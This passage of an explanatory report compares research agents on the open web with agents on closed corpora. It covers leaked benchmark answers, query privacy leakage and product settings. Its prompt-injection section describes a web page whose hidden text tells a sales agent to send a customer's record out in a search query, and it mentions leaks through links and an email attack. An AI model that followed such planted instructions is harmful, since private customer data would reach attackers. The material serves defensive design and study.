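| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 42 of 544 |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 507 of 2,089 |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 23 of 2,450 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 15.4% | 24.8% | 3 of 149 |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 9 of 298 |

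Web search improved scores on all six benchmarks. The 12-point gain on MedXpertQA is the most convincing, because the agent found leaked answers for fewer than 1 percent of the questions. It found them for almost a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, so the 15-point gain there is harder to interpret.

With search off, however, the agent had no documents, so the table compares searching the web with not searching. A good closed medical library might have provided much of the same gain.

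The same team ran a smaller test on the first 100 MedQA questions. Gemini Deep Research answered 99 correctly with web search and 97 without, and Step Deep Research answered 93 with it and 92 without. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, answered 87. The three products use different models, and Valyu has no score without search, so its lower score may have little to do with its sources. Medical exam questions are also a poor test of the value of newer information from the web.

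Results could differ in law and finance. Lawyers and analysts rely on licensed databases that an ordinary web search can't open, but they also need same-day rulings and prices.

### When the test answers are online

Wang and colleagues call the problem of leaked answers *search-time contamination*. An agent taking a public test may find the test itself on the web, and its score then partly measures how well it finds answer keys. They distinguish three types:

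- In *benchmark metadata leakage*, a search returns an address that points to the test, such as a page on a site that hosts datasets.
- In *question-context leakage*, the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or source passage but not the answer.
- In *explicit answer leakage*, the page contains both the question and the correct answer.

A program detected the first type by matching web addresses against a list of patterns, and the second by measuring the longest stretch of text that a page shared with the question. A language model judged whether a page gave away the answer. When checked against human labels on Medbullets, the model found 83.3 percent of the leaked answers and produced no false positives.

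Only explicit answer leakage consistently helped the agent. On MedQA, the agent's current answer was right in 7.7 percent of cases just before it found a leaked answer and in 89.7 percent one step later. The other two types had mixed effects. On MedMCQA, the agent answered only 61.7 percent of questions correctly when it had found the question's context but no answer, possibly because it searched longer on hard questions and so had more chances to find such pages.

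Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4 percent. That figure matches the difference between the agent's overall score on the Humanity's Last Exam subset (24.8 percent) and its score on the subset's questions with no suspicious address (20.8 percent). But an address on a dataset site is weak evidence of cheating, and the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. Based on the study's counts, excluding every question with a leaked answer would lower the score by about 2.5 points on MedMCQA, 1.5 on the Humanity's Last Exam subset, and less than half a point on the other four. These estimates are probably slightly low because the detector missed some leaks.

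A high leakage rate doesn't always mean a large effect. Gemini visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the 100 MedQA questions, yet web search raised its score by only two points.

Curated sources don't prevent contamination if the test was made from them. Valyu found no leaked answers on MedQA, but its leakage rate was 78 percent on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. The operator of a closed corpus can search it for the test questions beforehand and remove any documents that contain them. On the open web, an operator can only block known sites, as Nakano and colleagues did, and check the log afterwards.

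### Which design choice causes which risk

Contamination comes from what the corpus contains, so it can affect a fixed pipeline too. A program that sends the exact question to a search engine may be even more likely to find the answer key. The table sorts the main risks of searching by their source.

| Risk | What makes it possible | Fixed pipeline on the open web | Agent on a closed corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
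| Planted text | Outsiders can write to the corpus | Yes | Only if outsiders wrote some of the documents |
| Wasted or runaway searching | The model decides when to stop | No | Yes |
| Queries that reveal private facts | The model has read private material, and an outsider sees its queries | Only what the user typed | Only if an outsider hosts the search or can see its logs |
| Leaked test answers | The corpus contains them | Yes | Only if the operator left them in |

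Wasted searching depends only on the agent's autonomy, not on whether the corpus is open. According to Google's developer guide, *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, the agent decides how much to search. A typical task might take about 80 queries and cost $1 to $3, while the more thorough version might use up to 160 and cost $3 to $7. Google stops a task after 60 minutes, and OpenAI lets developers cap the number of tool calls. Closing the corpus wouldn't remove the need for such limits, since GPT-5.2 often hit its step limit even on the frozen BrowseComp-Plus corpus.

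### Text written by outsiders

Anyone who can publish a page can try to influence a system that reads it. The simplest way is to publish something false. Another is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

According to OpenAI's system card, an attacker may change the model's answer, for instance by making it recommend the wrong product, or may get the model to send private data somewhere the attacker can read it. The first harm can happen in any system that passes web text to a model, whoever wrote the query. The second also requires a way to send data out, which an agent has if it writes its own queries.

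OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a sales agent that can read customer records and search the web. The agent opens a customer's record, then searches for background on the customer's company. One result is an attacker's page containing an instruction, in invisible text, to include the record in the model's next request. If the model follows the instruction, it sends the customer's name and email address outside the company in what looks like an ordinary search.

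A fixed pipeline could not send that query, but it can still leak private data. A planted instruction can make the model add a link or image to its answer with private data in the address, and the data is sent when someone opens the link or image. OpenAI therefore advises developers to screen links before showing them to users.

Training can make simple attacks less successful. In OpenAI's February 2025 tests, text attacks succeeded 1.5 to 4.0 percent of the time before the company added its protections and at most 0.5 percent afterwards. Attacks that included images succeeded 5.4 to 18.5 percent of the time before and at most 2.6 percent afterwards. Most of these attacks only tried to make the model give a particular answer, such as "hacked", and OpenAI expected real ones to be more sophisticated. Even a very low success rate can be enough for an attacker who publishes thousands of pages.

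Private collections are also exposed if strangers can add to them. In 2025, security researchers showed that an email from an outsider could make an AI assistant leak data from the private mailbox it was searching.

Freezing a corpus doesn't remove text that attackers have already planted. But the operator can scan the documents once before admitting them, and attackers can't add new text after seeing how the system responds. If an attack does succeed, investigators can find the document and check every other run that retrieved it.

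### Queries that give away private facts

An agent can also leak private information without being attacked, by putting what it has read into a search query. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an observer could learn from such queries. The title refers to the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information that look harmless separately reveal something when combined.

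The benchmark has 3,403 questions in 1,001 chains. Within a chain, each question after the first builds on an earlier answer, and 790 of the chains require both private documents and the web. The private documents are synthetic files for three companies.

In one example, the agent searches the web twice for the 2020 growth in online traffic at a retailer called Lee's Market. The company's internal documents give the figure as 15 percent. The next question is about something else but depends on that number, so the agent includes "15%" in its third query. No single query links the figure to the retailer's growth, but an observer who sees all three can work it out.

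The observer in these tests was a language model that saw the agent's web queries in order and nothing else. Gurung and colleagues measured three levels of leakage:

- *Intent leakage* means that the observer can guess what the agent is researching.
- *Answer leakage* means that the observer can answer a question about the private documents when someone asks it.
- *Full-information leakage* means that the observer can state a true private fact without being asked a question about it.

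The main metric, "privacy leakage", is the share of runs in which the observer got at least one private answer or claim fully or partly right. It doesn't include intent leakage. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 344 chains about a company not in the training set.

| Training | Whole chain correct | Privacy leakage | Intent | Answer | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
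| None | 48.7% | 34.0% | 51.1% | 18.7% | 11.7% |
| For the task only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 63.5% | 28.5% | 17.1% |
| For the task and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 24.2% | 3.5% | 0.6% |

Training the model only to answer correctly made it leak more. Its web queries rose from 3.8 per chain to 7.4, which gave the observer more information. When the training also rewarded privacy, the model kept almost all of the gain in accuracy, and leakage fell to about a fifth of its original level.

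The privacy reward uses a second model that estimates the probability P that a set of queries reveals something private. Let w be the newest batch of queries and W all the recent queries including w. Two costs are then calculated:

direct cost = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

The agent's penalty is the larger of the direct cost and the mosaic cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the third query in the Lee's Market example has a P of 0.3 by itself, the first two have a P of 0.4 together, and all three have a P of 0.9. The direct cost is 0, but the mosaic cost is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent is penalised 0.4 for a query that looks harmless alone. Leakage was 15.1 percent when Gurung and colleagues penalised only batches that leaked by themselves, and 14.5 percent when they penalised only what a batch added in combination with others.

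The trained model protected privacy by writing its web queries differently. It made more of them than before training, at 5.1 per chain, but the share that named the company fell from 42.9 to 16.8 percent, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3 to 5.3 percent.

A stronger observer, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, inferred more. On 100 of the chains, it found privacy leakage in 52.0 percent of runs before privacy training and 14.3 percent after. It could still guess what the privacy-trained model was researching in 75.7 percent of runs. Revealing the topic alone could be a serious leak for a company considering a takeover.

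Simpler remedies also reduced leakage, though not for every model. An instruction not to reveal private information cut it from 9.7 to 1.9 percent for Gemma 4 31B but had no effect on StepFun-3.5-Flash. A program that stripped each web query of names and other details seen in the private documents worked better for the untrained Qwen model, cutting leakage from 34.0 to 11.6 percent with no loss of accuracy. The same program reduced the privacy-trained model's leakage to 2.0 percent.

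The absolute rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Gurung and colleagues kept only the web questions for which a model naturally put the earlier answer into its queries. Their observer also saw every query from a task in order, without other users' queries mixed in. They trained only models with up to 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently.

The "web" in all these tests was the frozen corpus of BrowseComp-Plus, so the leaks depended only on who could see the queries, not on changes to pages. An operator who searched the same documents on its own machines could keep outsiders from seeing its queries. If it used a copy hosted by another company, the corpus would still be closed, but the host would see every query.

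According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, queries sent to Microsoft's Bing carry no user, account or device identifiers. Removing these identifiers could make it harder for an observer to connect queries from the same task, though Gurung and colleagues didn't test this. It doesn't help much if the query itself names the company.

### Combining private documents with the web

An operator who needs both private documents and the web can arrange them in several ways, and each keeps a different part of the auditable boundary.

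OpenAI suggests splitting a sensitive task into two runs. The agent first searches the web without access to private data, and a second run can then read the private documents without web search. Private data can't leak through a search query because no model that has seen the data writes one. A planted instruction could remain in the notes from the first run, but the second run would have no search tool for sending data out.

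This design's weakness is that nothing learned from the private documents can guide the web search. Of the 790 MosaicLeaks chains that mix web and private questions, only 81 have all the web questions first. Gurung and colleagues built the benchmark to create such dependencies, so the share in ordinary work may be quite different. If the private documents must be read first, the operator can delete private details from each outgoing query, have another model check it, or ask a person to approve it.

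An agent can search the web for useful documents, which the operator reviews and adds to a versioned corpus. A second agent then answers only from that corpus. Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus in much this way. New pages become available to the second agent only after the next round of collecting. At first, it also can't answer questions the operator didn't foresee, but the operator can choose what to collect next by looking at which questions it declined. The operator needs permission to store the pages, and some search contracts limit storage.

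OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting that limits searches to pages OpenAI has already indexed or saved. The setting makes queries less likely to reach an outside search provider, but pages may be missing or old. OpenAI promises no schedule for updating them, and results may not show when OpenAI saved a page. Stored pages can still contain malicious instructions. OpenAI advises against using the setting when someone needs "audit-grade evidence" of what a page contained at a particular moment.

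**Giving one agent access to both private documents and the web** is the most flexible design, since the agent can switch between them freely. It also creates the conditions for the leaks in MosaicLeaks and the attack on the sales agent. Both OpenAI and Google warn developers about combining sensitive data with web access.

The table assumes that the operator versions its private documents and declares which model it uses.

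| Design | Can the operator list the corpus? | Does the operator control additions? | Can the operator restore past states? | Is there a record of what the model read? | Does the operator exclude or declare other sources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public research first | In the second run | In the second run | In the second run | Yes, with logs and saved pages | Yes, if it saves and declares the notes from the first run |
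| Discovery, then a pinned collection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a log | Yes |
| Stored web pages | No | No, the provider does | No | Partly | Only if it also controls the other tools |
| One agent with both | Private documents only | Private documents only | Private documents only | Yes, with a log and saved pages | It can declare the web but not list what was available there |

In the first two designs, an auditor can determine everything that was available when the system wrote its answer, but can't list what the earlier web search missed. If that search missed an important page, the final run couldn't read it.

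### Research products with the web turned off

Several current products let an agent do research without the web, though the setting isn't always where users expect it. According to OpenAI's developer guide, developers must provide at least one data source, which can be web search, a collection of uploaded files, or a server that gives the model access to other data, so they can choose to supply only files.

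ChatGPT's own version of deep research is less flexible. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the agent can use the public web and uploaded files by default, and users can restrict it to a list of sites. But if an administrator removes web search from someone's role, deep research may stop working for that person.

Google's agent more recently gained the option to exclude the web. In a forum thread called *Restrict Deep Research to provided files*, a developer using the December 2025 version asked how to do this and was told the feature was planned for the next version. According to Google's guide to the April 2026 version, developers can restrict the agent by listing its tools. But one example in the guide lists only file search, even though its prompt involves comparing a company report with "current public web news". Either the example wouldn't work or listing one tool doesn't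 turn off the others, so a developer who needs the web off should test the restriction. In the Gemini app, users can deselect Google Search, according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*.

Microsoft's Researcher agent uses no web data if an administrator turns off web search for the whole organisation, but Microsoft offers no way to allow or block particular sites.

| Product | Web search by default? | Can it do research with the web off? | Can it search only chosen sites? |
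|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research for developers | The developer chooses the tools | Yes | Yes, through the web search tool |
| Deep research in ChatGPT | Yes | Not reliably, since removing web access may disable it | Yes |
| Gemini Deep Research for developers | Yes | Apparently, by listing other tools | No such setting in the guide |
| Deep Research in the Gemini app | Yes | Yes | No such setting in the instructions |
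| Microsoft Researcher | If the organisation allows it | Yes, for the whole organisation | No |

An operator that turns off web access still has to meet the other requirements. A connected mailbox or document store still needs versioning. Uploaded files are easier to version because the operator can keep its own copies.

The products also keep different records. OpenAI's output for developers lists the agent's searches and the pages it opened, and the company can store this for 30 days. Thirty days would be too short for the shop, whose customer complained in August about an answer from June, so the shop would have to save its own copy. Microsoft logs every web query from its Copilot assistant and lets administrators match it to the user's request and the answer. Administrators can use this log to check whether private information left the organisation in a query, but not to find out what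 else the search engine could have returned.
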